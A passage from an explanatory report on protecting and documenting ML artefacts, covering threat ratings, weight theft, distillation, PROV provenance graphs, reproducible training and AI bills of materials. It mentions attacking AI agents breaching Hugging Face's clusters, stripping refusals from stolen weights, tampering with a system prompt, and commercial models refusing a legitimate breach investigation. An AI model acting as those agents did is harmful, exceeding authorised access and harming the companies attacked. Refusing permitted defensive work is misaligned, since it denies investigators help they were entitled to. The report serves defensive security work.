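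Hugging Face closed the route that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. It also tightened the controls on what could run on its clusters. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, so the company changed its alarms to reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. It advised users to replace their own access keys as a precaution. Replacing the credentials made the stolen ones useless, but the company cannot do the same for the internal datasets, which remain readable to anyone who has a copy.

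### Loss

Loss attracts less news coverage than theft, perhaps because nobody else gains from it. Data can be effectively lost without being deleted, as in the Apertus team's abandoned training run, where the launch scripts couldn't find it.

The usual remedy for loss is to keep more copies, which makes theft easier. If the firm stores its letters on a server, a backup drive and a cloud service, a thief needs to get into only one of the three. Encrypting the backups helps, since a thief would also need the decryption key. But the firm has to keep that key safe, because the backups are unreadable without it. The firm should therefore back up only the files it couldn't make or fetch again.

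### Rating the artefacts

The table gives illustrative ratings for the invented firm. "High" means the harm is plausible and could hurt patients or do damage the firm can't repair. "Medium" means the firm would lose weeks of work or a commercial advantage. "Low" means the harm is unlikely, trivial or quick to fix.

| Artefact | Theft | Accidental exposure | Tampering | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
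| Downloaded weights | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Final weights | High | High | High | Low |
| Checkpoints | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Training letters and clinicians' summaries | High | High | High | High |
| Test letters | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Tokeniser | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Configuration file | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Cleaning script and notebooks | Medium | High | High | Medium |
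| Container image and framework settings | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Training logs | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| System prompt | Low | Low | High | Low |

The letters and summaries rate high in every category. A patient's medical history can stay sensitive for life, and removing names doesn't always prevent someone from identifying a patient by a rare illness or an unusual accident. The clinics may have the original letters, but only the firm has the summaries. If each summary took a clinician five minutes, replacing 40,000 of them would take more than 3,300 hours.

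The final weights rate high for theft because they are the firm's product and because a model can repeat passages from its training data. The downloaded weights rate low for theft because they are free on the internet. They rate higher than the final weights for loss because the firm can repeat its own fine-tuning but not the publisher's training.

Notebooks have a higher risk of exposure than of theft, because engineers share them without thinking and a thief who wanted the letters would take the dataset instead. The configuration file would also have a high exposure risk if somebody had pasted an access key into it. The container image holds nothing secret, but a malicious program hidden inside it would run next to the letters and the weights.

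Tampering with the test letters is rated medium because replacing them would do little harm unless the model was also bad. Altering the logs wouldn't harm the model, but an insider who had changed the training data would have a good reason to do it. The system prompt clearly warrants a high rating. In a few seconds, an attacker could delete the instruction never to guess a dose, and the summaries might look normal for weeks.

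Other developers would rate the same files differently. A company that had spent months training a large model from scratch would rate the loss of its final weights high. It would also guard its configuration files and logs more closely, because they record expensive experiments. If it trained only on public web pages, the theft of its raw data would hardly matter, although a thief might still want to know which pages it had chosen.

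### The argument for putting weights first

Many people who work on AI security think that a developer should protect the confidentiality of its weights before anything else. The argument has four premises:

1. The weights, with the architecture and tokeniser, are enough to run the model.
2. They are costly to produce.
3. They are easy to copy.
4. Nobody can undo their theft.

If all four conditions hold, a single theft can give the thief the benefit of everything the developer spent, and the developer cannot recover it.

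The weights are enough to run the model if the thief has the hardware, and no other artefact comes as close to working on its own. Someone who stole a configuration file would still have to supply the data and pay for the training before they could run a model. The firm's 16 GB of weights would fit on a single good GPU. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2,000 GB, which would fill 25 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each and leave no room for the computation. A government or a large company could afford that hardware, but most individuals could not. A thief would also lack the harness and other software that make a product like Claude Code useful.

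Having a model's weights is enough to use it, but not necessary, as the Mythos case shows. The forum members reportedly used the model through a supplier's systems, so guarding the weight files better wouldn't have kept them out. Someone who gets in this way still depends on the developer's computers, however, which gives the developer at least a chance to see what they do and stop them.

The cost of producing weights varies enormously. A common estimate for training is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Suppose the firm's letters average 1,000 tokens and the model is trained on all 40,000 of them three times, for a total of 120 million tokens. With 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning takes about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or four hours on a GPU that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If the publisher trained the original model on 7 trillion tokens, the same formula gives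 about 230,000 GPU-hours. These figures are illustrative and leave out failed runs, staff and data. Even so, the publisher paid for most of the computation and then gave the weights away, while the firm spent its own money mainly on the clinicians' summaries.

Weights are easy to copy, but so are other files. On a connection that carries a gigabit per second, the firm's model would take about two minutes to copy and the trillion-parameter model about four and a half hours. Other valuable secrets are usually far smaller. At 40 bytes a line, the 500,000 lines of Claude Code would come to only 20 MB, and Ding's 2,000 pages would be smaller still if they were plain text. Weights are among the hardest artefacts to take unnoticed, because an unexpected transfer of 2,000 GB stands out. A thief could make the transfer less noticeable by spreading it over the roughly 11 months that Ding's uploads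 went on, which would mean taking about 6 GB of the larger model a day.

Theft is hard to undo. The Claude Code leak shows how quickly public copies spread, and a court can order a thief to delete a file but can't easily check for hidden copies. But this applies to every artefact that people can read, and it may be less serious for weights than for some others, since better models come out every few months and a stolen one loses value. The letters don't go out of date in the same way, and neither do some algorithmic insights, which a rival can reuse in later models.

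The argument therefore depends on the premises being true together. Nearly all files are easy to copy, and for most of them the effects of copying are permanent. The weights of a large private model also contain the result of enormous spending, in a form that somebody can use at once. It makes sense for a company that has trained such a model to protect the weights first. The invented firm should protect the letters and summaries first, because they cost more to make than the fine-tuning did and because their exposure would hurt people outside the firm.

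The four premises also concern only the developer's property. If a model could help people carry out cyberattacks, as Anthropic believes Mythos could, its theft would endanger the public too. A thief who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The danger to the public would be a reason to protect the weights even if the model had cost nothing to make.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

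A developer that publishes a model's weights no longer has to pay to protect them from theft, because anyone may download them. The weights are still enough to run the model and may have been very expensive to produce. The developer may have other secrets to protect, such as its training data or an unreleased successor.

Integrity matters at least as much after the weights are published as before. A company that keeps its weights private can check its own copy. Once they are public, thousands of people may download them, convert them to other formats and pass them on, and anyone along the way can change them. A hospital that receives the firm's model depends on the original publisher, the site that hosted the files, and the firm. If somebody altered the weights at the original publisher, the change could survive the firm's fine-tuning and affect patients' records. Publication makes such changes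 easier to detect, because independent users can compare their copies. It also protects against loss, since someone else probably still has the file if the publisher's servers fail.

Publishing a model's weights is as hard to undo as having them stolen. A user who ignores the Apertus developers' advice to replace old weights still has a model trained on data that someone may have asked the developers to delete. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability after release, users can likewise keep the weights they have, and the developer can't stop them from removing the safeguards.

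There are still good reasons to publish weights. Researchers can examine an open-weight model directly, and a small firm can adapt one that it couldn't afford to train. The owner of sensitive data can run the model without sending the data to anyone else. Hugging Face benefited from this after the July breach. Its investigators first tried to use commercial language models to analyse a record of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. The models refused because the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. The analysis took hours rather than the days it would usually have taken, and they didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the record outside the company.

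Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this story because its business is open models, though it says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. The episode is evidence against the view that open weights mainly help attackers. The attacking agents probably came from a company that keeps its leading models private, while the defenders relied on a public model. A single incident can't settle which side benefits more overall. The answer probably depends on the model, because running one without supervision helps an attacker much more if it is very capable.

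### Distillation, a harm that file protection cannot stop

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make a smaller, cheaper version. A competitor can also do it with someone else's model, using only the access that any customer has.

Suppose the firm sells summaries at a penny each. A rival collects 40,000 clinic letters of its own, submits them and stores each letter with the summary it receives. It then fine-tunes an open-weight model to produce the same summaries. The rival pays £400 for a set of labels comparable to the one that took the firm's clinicians more than 3,300 hours to produce. It never accesses the firm's weights, letters or configuration file, so encryption and hashes do not prevent this.

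The copying works better if the service reveals how likely the model thought each possible next token was. For every token, the rival can then train its model to minimise

−Σ p(v) log q(v)

where the sum runs over all the tokens v in the vocabulary, p(v) is the probability that the firm's model gave to v, and q(v) is the probability that the rival's model gives to it. The value is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. If the firm's model gave 70% to "daily" and 25% to "weekly", the rival learns that the model was unsure and what it was unsure about. If the service returns only text, the rival sees "daily" and has to treat it as certain. Hiding the probabilities therefore slows the rival down, but the text alone is still useful training data.

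A distilled model is an imperfect copy. It tends to be weakest on the kinds of letters that the rival never submitted, and it picks up the original's mistakes along with its skills. The rival also needs a starting model that is good enough to learn the task. These are minor obstacles for a narrow job such as summarising letters. Copying everything that a large general-purpose model can do would take far more questions, and the result would probably still fall short of the original. The copy may also lack the original's safeguards, because if the rival collects only helpful answers, the training data may contain few examples of refusing a harmful request.

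The available defences apply to the service, not the files. The firm can limit how many letters each customer submits, look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and forbid distillation in its contracts. But a determined rival can open more accounts, and a contract is useful only if the firm can find out who broke it. Strict limits also inconvenience honest customers, such as a hospital with a backlog of 40,000 letters, whose requests would look much like the rival's.

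## What a full provenance record contains and how it is captured

The hospital may also ask the invented firm for the model's full provenance. "Full" can mean that the record identifies every input, traces every derivation, or contains enough information to rebuild the model. Each standard is harder and more expensive to meet than the one before.

### Identifying, tracing and rebuilding

An identifying record lists everything that went into the model, with a hash or an exact version for each item, so the firm can tell whether a file on its server is the one it used. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) gives a long list of what to record. For data, it includes the source, who collected it and when, the rules for excluding examples, and who labelled the rest. For the model, it includes any earlier model that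 training started from, the hyperparameters, the source code and the software environment. At 500 MB a second, the firm could hash its 16 GB of weights in about half a minute, but finding the inputs that nobody thought to list takes much longer.

A tracing record also lists each step, with the files it read and wrote, who ran it and when. Without this information, a firm with two cleaned datasets and three models could identify all five and still not know which dataset went into which model. More detail takes more work. A single entry for all 40,000 letters is easy to write. Separate entries for each letter in its original, cleaned and tokenised forms would number 120,000. They would take up only 24 MB at 200 bytes each, but the engineers would have to make every script track individual letters, which is awkward when a script joins several letters into one long training example.

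A record for rebuilding a model has to include the inputs themselves, because nobody can recover a letter from its hash. It also needs the code, the software environment and the order of the steps, and SE-ML advises teams to keep the scripts that launch each experiment. Vonderhaar and colleagues used such a record to rebuild a linear regression, a very small model that fits a straight line to data points. They followed the recorded steps in Microsoft Excel, removing the empty entries, standardising the inputs and fitting the line, and got the same line as the original code. Rebuilding a language model takes far more computation, rarely gives exactly the same weights, and may be impossible if the firm has had to delete the letters.

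### The W3C PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, publishes a general model of provenance called PROV. It has three basic classes, linked by named relations. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or a weight file. An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as a training run. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an entity or activity.

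| Relation | What it links | Example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity to an entity it read | Fine-tuning used the cleaned letters |
| wasGeneratedBy | An entity to the activity that made it | The final weights wasGeneratedBy fine-tuning |
| wasDerivedFrom | An entity to an earlier entity | The cleaned letters wasDerivedFrom the original letters |
| wasAssociatedWith | An activity to a responsible agent | Fine-tuning wasAssociatedWith an engineer |
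| wasAttributedTo | An entity to a responsible agent | A summary wasAttributedTo a clinician |
| actedOnBehalfOf | One agent to another | The engineer actedOnBehalfOf the firm |

The links point from a result back to its origin. Together, the items and links form a network, called a graph, that a computer can search.

Suppose the firm has cleaned its letters twice, using a stricter script the second time, and has fine-tuned three models. Models A and B both started from the downloaded weights, whereas model C started from model A. Leaving out tokenisation, the container image and the people, the graph looks like this, with a comma standing for separate links:

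```
letters 1       wasGeneratedBy   cleaning 1
cleaning 1      used             original letters, script 1
letters 2       wasGeneratedBy   cleaning 2
cleaning 2      used             original letters, script 2

model A         wasGeneratedBy   fine-tuning A
fine-tuning A   used             letters 1, downloaded weights, configuration A
model B         wasGeneratedBy   fine-tuning B
fine-tuning B   used             letters 2, downloaded weights, configuration B
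model C         wasGeneratedBy   fine-tuning C
fine-tuning C   used             letters 2, model A, configuration C
```

A graph like this records what happened, which may differ from what the engineers planned. *Workflow Provenance in the Lifecycle of Scientific Machine Learning* (2020) sets out PROV-ML, an extension of PROV that stores both the planned steps (prospective provenance) and the steps that were run (retrospective provenance). An earlier paper on the same extension, *Provenance Data in the Machine Learning Lifecycle in Computational Science and Engineering* (2019), argues that a record is harder to query if it doesn't clearly distinguish the two. If the firm's plan requires a cleaning step before every fine-tuning, for example, an engineer can search for runs that skipped it. Someone who didn't know the plan couldn't spot the omission from the log of a single run.

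### Searching the graph forwards and backwards

Suppose a patient withdraws a letter and the firm wants to know which models it affected. An engineer starts at the original letters and follows the links in reverse. She finds every activity that used the letters, then everything those activities generated, and repeats this until she finds nothing new. Both cleaning runs used the original letters, so the search reaches both cleaned datasets and then all three models.

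If the firm tracked individual letters, she can give a narrower answer. Suppose the stricter script rejected this letter as an unreadable scan, so it is in letters 1 but not in letters 2. Model B is unaffected. Model A learned from the letter, and model C learned from it indirectly because its training started from model A's weights. Someone who checked only the dataset used for model C would have wrongly cleared that model. Duplicates can also mislead, because if a script drops a letter after keeping another copy, the patient's words are still in the dataset. The firm therefore needs to know which copy the script kept.

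The search finds every model that the letter could have influenced but doesn't measure the influence. The letter, one of 40,000, may have made no noticeable difference to a model, or the model may have memorised an unusual phrase from it. *yProv4ML* (2025), which describes a library for recording training runs in PROV's format, lists the contribution of each training example as possible future work.

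The same graph also helps when a model makes errors. Suppose model C starts to output some doses that are ten times too high. The engineer follows the links back from model C and finds nine possible causes, which are almost everything in the graph: configuration C, letters 2, model A, configuration A, letters 1, the downloaded weights, both cleaning scripts and the original letters.

Comparing the models narrows the search. If model A makes the same mistake and model B doesn't, the fault probably lies in something that model A depends on and model B doesn't. That leaves letters 1, script 1 and configuration A. The engineer opens script 1 and finds that it removed full stops from the letters and summaries, turning "2.5 mg" into "25 mg". To confirm the cause, she would still need to correct the script and train model A again, because the fault could also come from a combination of inputs or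 an unlucky random seed.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a systematic review by Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), describes AI Passport, a provenance system built for medical AI. It uses PROV to connect datasets, the removal of patients' identities, training and human approvals in a graph. Users can search the graph with SPARQL, a query language for linked data, or read the same information on ordinary pages.

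### How engineers capture the record

The firm can collect most of its graph automatically, starting with content-addressed storage, which files each item under its own hash. Git already does this for code. It identifies each commit, or saved state of a project, by a hash that covers the project's files and the previous commit. If an engineer changes one character of the cleaning script, the new version gets a new address, and the old version stays where it was. The system can also hash a list of hashes. Nirujan and colleagues describe software called HyCoSS that combines the hashes of the data, preprocessing scripts, settings and weights into a single value, which changes if any of those files changes.

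Since Git handles large files badly, many teams pair it with DVC (Data Version Control). When an engineer runs `dvc add letters`, DVC hashes the dataset, stores it under that hash outside Git, and writes a short text file containing the hash. The engineer commits this text file along with the cleaning script, so one Git commit identifies both the dataset and the script.

DVC can run the processing steps too. The engineer lists the command, inputs and outputs of each step in `dvc.yaml`. The command `dvc repro` then runs the steps whose inputs have changed and writes the hashes of their inputs and outputs to `dvc.lock`. In PROV-ML's terms, `dvc.yaml` holds the prospective provenance and `dvc.lock` holds much of the retrospective provenance. LIFEDATA, another system in the review by Nirujan and colleagues, uses Git and DVC to record changes to a dataset, the people who labelled it, and the checkpoints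 from each round of training.

During training, an experiment tracker takes over. MLflow, a widely used open-source tracker, groups everything about a run under one identifier: its parameters (the settings), its metrics (measurements such as the loss), its tags and any files the engineer wants to keep. Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues (2026), in *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?*, print a minimal example that saves a learning rate of 0.1, five loss values falling from 1.0 to 0.35, and a text file. MLflow also offers autologging, which records the settings and measurements of supported training libraries without a separate line of code for each. The core of the firm's training script might look like this:

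```python
mlflow.autolog()
with mlflow.start_run(run_name="fine-tuning A"):
    mlflow.set_tag("data_commit", data_commit)
    mlflow.set_tag("image_digest", image_digest)
    mlflow.set_tag("gpu", torch.cuda.get_device_name())
    train(config)
```

The first tag links the run to the exact letters, and the second links it to the container image. The image's digest covers only the software inside the image. The GPU and its driver (the program that controls it) are part of the machine that runs the container, so the script has to log them separately. This script logs the GPU but not the driver's version, which would be worth adding.

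The record is now spread across Git, DVC and MLflow. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes that most machine-learning frameworks keep provenance in their own formats, which makes it hard to share the data or combine tools. The paper describes MLflow2PROV, a program that addresses this by extracting a PROV graph from MLflow's experiments and adding information from the project's Git repository. In this graph, a training run becomes an activity, its datasets and weights become entities, and the people named in the Git history become agents. The program can only convert what MLflow and Git contain, so if the firm forgot to log the data version, the graph will not link the run to the letters.

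Some teams record the run in PROV's format from the start. Vonderhaar and colleagues used yProv4ML for this because, in their view, MLflow, DVC and similar tools are not built to record preprocessing steps or the choice of data features. That slightly overstates the tools' limits, since DVC can store the hash of a preprocessing script and an engineer can add any note to an MLflow run. But neither tool prompts the team to record why it excluded certain examples or who made the decision, so that information is often missing.

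### What automatic capture misses

Automatic tools record only the events they can detect, so they miss much of the work done on a dataset. Suppose a clinician opens the file of summaries in a spreadsheet and corrects 12 of them. DVC will compute a new hash the next time someone adds the file, so the record will show that the file changed, but not who changed it or why. The firm can find such gaps by searching its graph for entities that have no wasGeneratedBy link and didn't come from outside the firm.

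Notebooks also leave gaps, since engineers can run blocks out of order or more than once. For example, one block might remove the first line of each letter, which holds the clinic's address. If the engineer accidentally runs it twice, it also removes the first line of the medical text. The saved notebook contains the block only once, so anyone who reruns the notebook from top to bottom will get a different dataset. The usual remedy is to restart the notebook and run every block in order before saving the results, or to move the final code into a script. Nirujan and colleagues also describe DocML, an add-on for a popular notebook program that links documentation to the code and prompts developers to fill it in as they work.

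A script may depend on a web page that nobody thinks of as an input. If the firm's cleaning script downloads a current list of drug names each time it runs, it can produce different letters in March and June. The script's hash stays the same, so the engineer has to save a copy of the list with every run.

Decisions made in conversation are the hardest to capture. Two engineers might agree by phone to leave out 1,500 letters from one clinic because its summaries were poor. The tools would record a dataset of 38,500 letters, and a year later nobody would know whether the missing letters had been left out on purpose or lost through a fault. To prevent this, one of the engineers would need to explain the decision in the commit message, where a single sentence would be enough.

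Documentation written after the work is done also goes out of date, because the data, code and settings keep changing while the description stays the same. Nirujan and colleagues call this code–document drift. A record produced during the run avoids it, although it may be less readable.

### Why a complete record may not give the same weights

Even if the firm recorded everything, rerunning the training might produce slightly different weights. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each calculation. A computer that kept only three digits would add 0.4 to 100 and round the result down to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it first added the two small numbers to get 0.8, then added 100, it would round 100.8 up to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones, and training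 involves an enormous number of additions.

The engineer doesn't usually choose the order in which numbers are added. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processors and combines the partial sums, and the split can change with the number of GPUs or the size of the batch. Some software also times several versions of the same calculation and picks the fastest, which may not be the same one every time. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of training an 8-billion-parameter model on four GPUs instead of two, with everything else unchanged. Repeating the run on two GPUs gave identical results, but moving to four changed some of the model's predictions before training began, and then the loss during training. When they stored numbers in a 4-bit format, which saves memory and time, 18 times as many predicted tokens changed as with a common 16-bit format.

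Different hardware introduces further discrepancies. *Hawkeye* (2026) separates software causes, such as the order of additions, from hardware causes, such as the way a GPU's matrix-multiplication units hold intermediate results. According to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), NVIDIA's documentation for cuDNN, its library of neural-network operations, states that no routine guarantees identical results across GPU architectures.

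*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains several of these hardware differences. A chip can calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, or multiply, round, add and round again. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Random numbers are a bigger problem because each type of chip has its own random-number generator, so the same seed gives different numbers on different chips. That is one reason to save the seed together with the GPU type and framework version.

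The order of the training data can also change. Many data-loading programs divide the data among the GPUs before shuffling, so a run on eight GPUs groups the examples differently from a run on four. Donaghy and colleagues avoided this by fixing one sequence of training examples for the whole run, then assigning them to the GPUs in turn. With four GPUs, example 13 goes to GPU 1 (the remainder when 13 is divided by 4), and with eight it goes to GPU 5. In either case, the model learns from it at the same step.

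#### How much the differences matter

Small numerical differences often leave a model's overall performance almost unchanged. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model answered the same requests on two NVIDIA GPUs with the same architecture. Its outputs differed in about 58% of calls, but no accuracy figure changed by more than one percentage point, and all nine rechecked conclusions held.

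The effect is sometimes much larger. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements of a 7-billion-parameter model whose accuracy varied by up to nine points with the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU generation. The length of its answers also varied by thousands of tokens, which may explain the gap between the two results. When a model writes a long chain of reasoning, one different token near the beginning can lead to a different answer. Both comparisons involve running a finished model rather than training one, but they matter for a rebuild because people judge the new model by its scores.

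Changing the random seed for training can also change the score substantially. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model with identical settings apart from the seed. Accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points, a larger difference than any tested change to the data or training method produced. The model's reasoning hardly changed in length and was always in Greek, as intended. Three runs of one configuration can't establish how large the variation usually is. But if the firm rebuilt its model with another seed and the new model scored three points lower, it couldn't conclude that its record was wrong. It would need to run several seeds and compare the ranges.

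#### The cost of an exact rebuild

Engineers can remove all these differences if they accept slower training. Many frameworks have a deterministic mode, which repeats a run exactly on the same machines. A stricter approach makes every machine perform the additions in the same order. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a library from Gensyn that does this. Donaghy and colleagues, who work at Gensyn, used it to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. The run took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs, and the training software was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than ordinary PyTorch, depending on the number of machines. The team published the data, the code, a checkpoint from every 100 steps and a hash for each step, so outsiders can repeat any step on their own computer.

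Rhyner and colleagues found a method with less overhead for 4-bit training. The order of additions doesn't affect a sum if rounding happens only at the end. In their tests, GPUs already had enough digits to add the numbers exactly for 99.2% of matrix multiplication results. Their software checks whether the additions were exact and recalculates any results it can't confirm. For some operations, the check would rarely succeed, so the software does the slower exact calculation straight away. These operations account for about half to two-thirds of the matrix arithmetic in a training step, so the method still has noticeable overhead.

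| Method | Identical results across | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic mode of the Megatron Core framework, as listed by Rhyner and colleagues | Repeated runs on the same setup | 2% more time |
| Exact sums, Rhyner and colleagues | Different numbers of GPUs, and NVIDIA and AMD GPUs | 11.8–60.5% more time than ordinary 4-bit training, on larger inputs |
| Fixed order, Donaghy and colleagues | Ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs | 5.2–6.8 times as long as ordinary PyTorch |

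The overheads aren't strictly comparable, because each is measured against a different baseline. The experiments also differ in length, since Donaghy and colleagues trained a complete model, whereas Rhyner and colleagues compared AMD and NVIDIA GPUs over only 200 steps. Large developers are also interested in the problem. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that the software used to train DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end.

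Whether an exact rebuild is worth the money depends on the size of the run. The invented firm's fine-tuning takes four hours, so even a slowdown of 6.8 times would lengthen it to only about 27 hours. For the publisher of the original model, a slowdown of 5.2 times would turn 230,000 GPU-hours into about 1.2 million. Exactness left Donaghy and colleagues with a weaker model, because they could train on only a tenth of the data that a comparable open model had used. The firm's exact record would also go back only as far as the weights it downloaded, so the firm would depend on the publisher's record for anything earlier.

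### How complete records are in practice

Public models are the best available evidence of how much developers write down. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected information on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They reconstructed family trees from tags in which developers name the model they started from. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations.

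Such trees are useful, but they depend on developers adding the tag. A fine-tuned model without one appears to have no parent. The tag also normally gives only the parent's name, not a hash or an exact version. If the publisher replaces the weights, as the Apertus developers plan to do, a reader can't tell from the tag which weights the child came from. Creation dates are also unreliable for older models, because Hugging Face began tracking them on 2 March 2022 and gave every earlier model that date.

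About 67% of the models had a model card, the documentation page where a developer describes a model's purpose, training and limits. The median card had 238 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. A derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and roughly 30% of derived models had cards with wording that marked them as automatically generated. An automatic card may list the training settings more accurately than one written by a person, but the program that generates it has no access to the developer's reasons for choosing the data.

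Model cards have become more common since *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found them for 42.8% of 74,970 models, though those models received 90.5% of the downloads. Part of the increase may come from automatically generated cards. The paper also found that developers left many sections empty, so a model that has a card may still be poorly documented.

Laufer and colleagues also compared licences across 320,065 pairs of parent and child models. The licence changed in about 15% of the pairs, often from restrictive to more permissive. Some of these changes may break the parent's terms. The invented firm should therefore check the licence of every ancestor of its model instead of relying on the licence shown on the download page.

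Information about training data is scarcer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied the download history of 851,000 Hugging Face models. Models whose developers had disclosed their training data and made it available received 79.3% of downloads in 2022, but only 39% by 2025. These figures measure downloads, so the drop doesn't mean that developers withdrew published data. Users largely moved from older, smaller models to newer ones with less open data. Hugging Face's own records were often too sparse for the study, so Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to look up the ancestry, training methods and data sources of 2,875 popular models.

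These studies only checked for signs of an identifying record, which many models lacked. None tested whether anyone could trace or rebuild the models. Companies may keep better records privately, since they have obvious reasons to know how they made their own models, but outsiders can't check.

The use of tracking tools gives indirect evidence about developers' habits. Zampetti and colleagues started with 53,925 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that depended on at least one of eight tools for managing machine learning. They removed tutorials, projects not written in Python and projects with fewer than ten stars (users' bookmarks), then analysed 969 projects that used the tools in their code. Weights & Biases, a commercial service with an open-source library, appeared in 447 of them and MLflow in 400. Only 24 projects ran any of the eight tools in GitHub's automated workflows.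 In most of the others, the record probably depends on an engineer remembering to start the tracker. The sample can't show how common tracking is overall, because every project in it used one of the tools.

Nirujan and colleagues cite the same study as an analysis of 53,925 repositories, which overstates its sample more than fiftyfold. Their own review covers 44 studies, of which they chose 29 from 2,590 database records, found 11 by following citations, and added four from recent conferences. The review covers responsible AI in the running of machine-learning systems, not provenance tools in general. Many of the studies proposed a design or built a prototype, and few followed a system through long-term use in a real organisation. One looked at 85 open-source projects that used libraries for fairness, privacy or explaining a model's decisions. Even in these projects, developers mostly logged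 technical measurements and rarely saved the fairness or privacy results.

The choice of studies was somewhat subjective. When two of the reviewers separately judged the full texts, their agreement score was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their differences by discussion, but another team might have chosen a noticeably different set. The lack of long-term tests is still a problem for the invented firm, which can find many designs for a provenance record but very little evidence about which ones engineers will still be filling in after two years.

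## Bills of materials for AI systems

The invented firm can keep its own provenance record in any form that suits its engineers, but it has less freedom when it sends the record to a hospital or a regulator. A hospital may buy software from dozens of suppliers, so it needs the same fields from all of them, in a file that a program can search. The firm also has reasons to share only part of the record, because the full graph would show which clinic's summaries it rejected and how many trial runs failed. A rival would find those details more useful than the hospital would.

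An AI bill of materials is a structured list of the models, datasets, software and other components in an AI system. A supplier writes it to share with others. It grew out of the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components in an ordinary program. If someone finds a security flaw in a component, customers can check their SBOMs to see which of their programs contain that component.

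A bill of materials lists what a model was made from, but not its full history as a provenance graph does. For model C in the earlier example, the bill would name model A as the model it came from and letters 2 as its training data. It could leave out the fine-tuning run, the engineer who started it and everything about model B. A reader with only this bill couldn't tell that model C had learned indirectly from the withdrawn letter, because letters 1 would appear only in model A's bill. A model card, unlike a bill, is mainly for people to read, but the two overlap because a program that writes a bill often takes its information from the card.

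### The G7 minimum elements

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which proposes what such a list should contain. Cybersecurity agencies from the seven G7 countries drafted it with the European Commission. It groups 50 elements into seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What the elements describe |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself, including its author, date and signature |
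| System-level properties | 9 | The whole product, including its components and how data flows between them |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, origin, training and limits |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's identity, contents, origin and sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system runs on |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and where to find known flaws |
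| Key performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to attack, and operating figures such as uptime |

The model elements include a name, identifiers, a version, a date and a producer. A model can have several producers, so the firm could name both itself and the publisher of the downloaded weights. The list should also give a hash and the algorithm that produced it. The agencies suggest hashing the weights, the model file or other related files, but don't specify which ones a supplier must hash. The firm could therefore follow the guidance by hashing only its weights, but the hospital then couldn't use the list to detect a swapped entry in the tokeniser.

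The agencies include lineage in the model's description, alongside its abilities and limitations, rather than in a separate element. Lineage here means information about the earlier model that the developer fine-tuned or distilled. A sentence would be enough, but programs can't reliably extract lineage from prose. The relationship field in the metadata cluster is a better place for it, because that field can record that one component largely derives from another.

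Training properties cover the kind of learning and the later stages, such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The firm could write that it fine-tuned the model on letters paired with clinicians' summaries. It would have to link to the publisher's documentation for the earlier stages.

Besides a name and an identifier, each dataset has eight elements. The entries below are illustrative.

| Dataset element | Entry for the cleaned letters |
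|---|---|
| Description | Private dataset for fine-tuning |
| Content | 40,000 clinic letters with summaries, stored as text |
| Hash | The hash of the dataset file |
| Provenance | Clinics supplied the letters. A script removed duplicates, patients' names and unreadable scans. Clinicians wrote the summaries |
| Statistical properties | Average length of 1,000 tokens |
| Sensitivity | Medical records that might still identify a patient |
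| Dependency relationship | Derives from the original letters, through the cleaning script |
| Licence | For the firm's use only |

The hospital can't check the dataset's hash, because it doesn't have the letters. An auditor at the firm's office could check it, and the firm itself might need the hash a year later to show which version it used.

The elements are voluntary, and the agencies intend them to supplement an ordinary software list. They also accept "unknown" for some values, including a model's version if the producer didn't give one, and its hash if the list's author doesn't have the file, as when a company uses the model only through an online service. The group considered adding an element for how much an AI system can do on its own, but decided against it, partly because countries may handle the question through safety rules.

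### The general list for software

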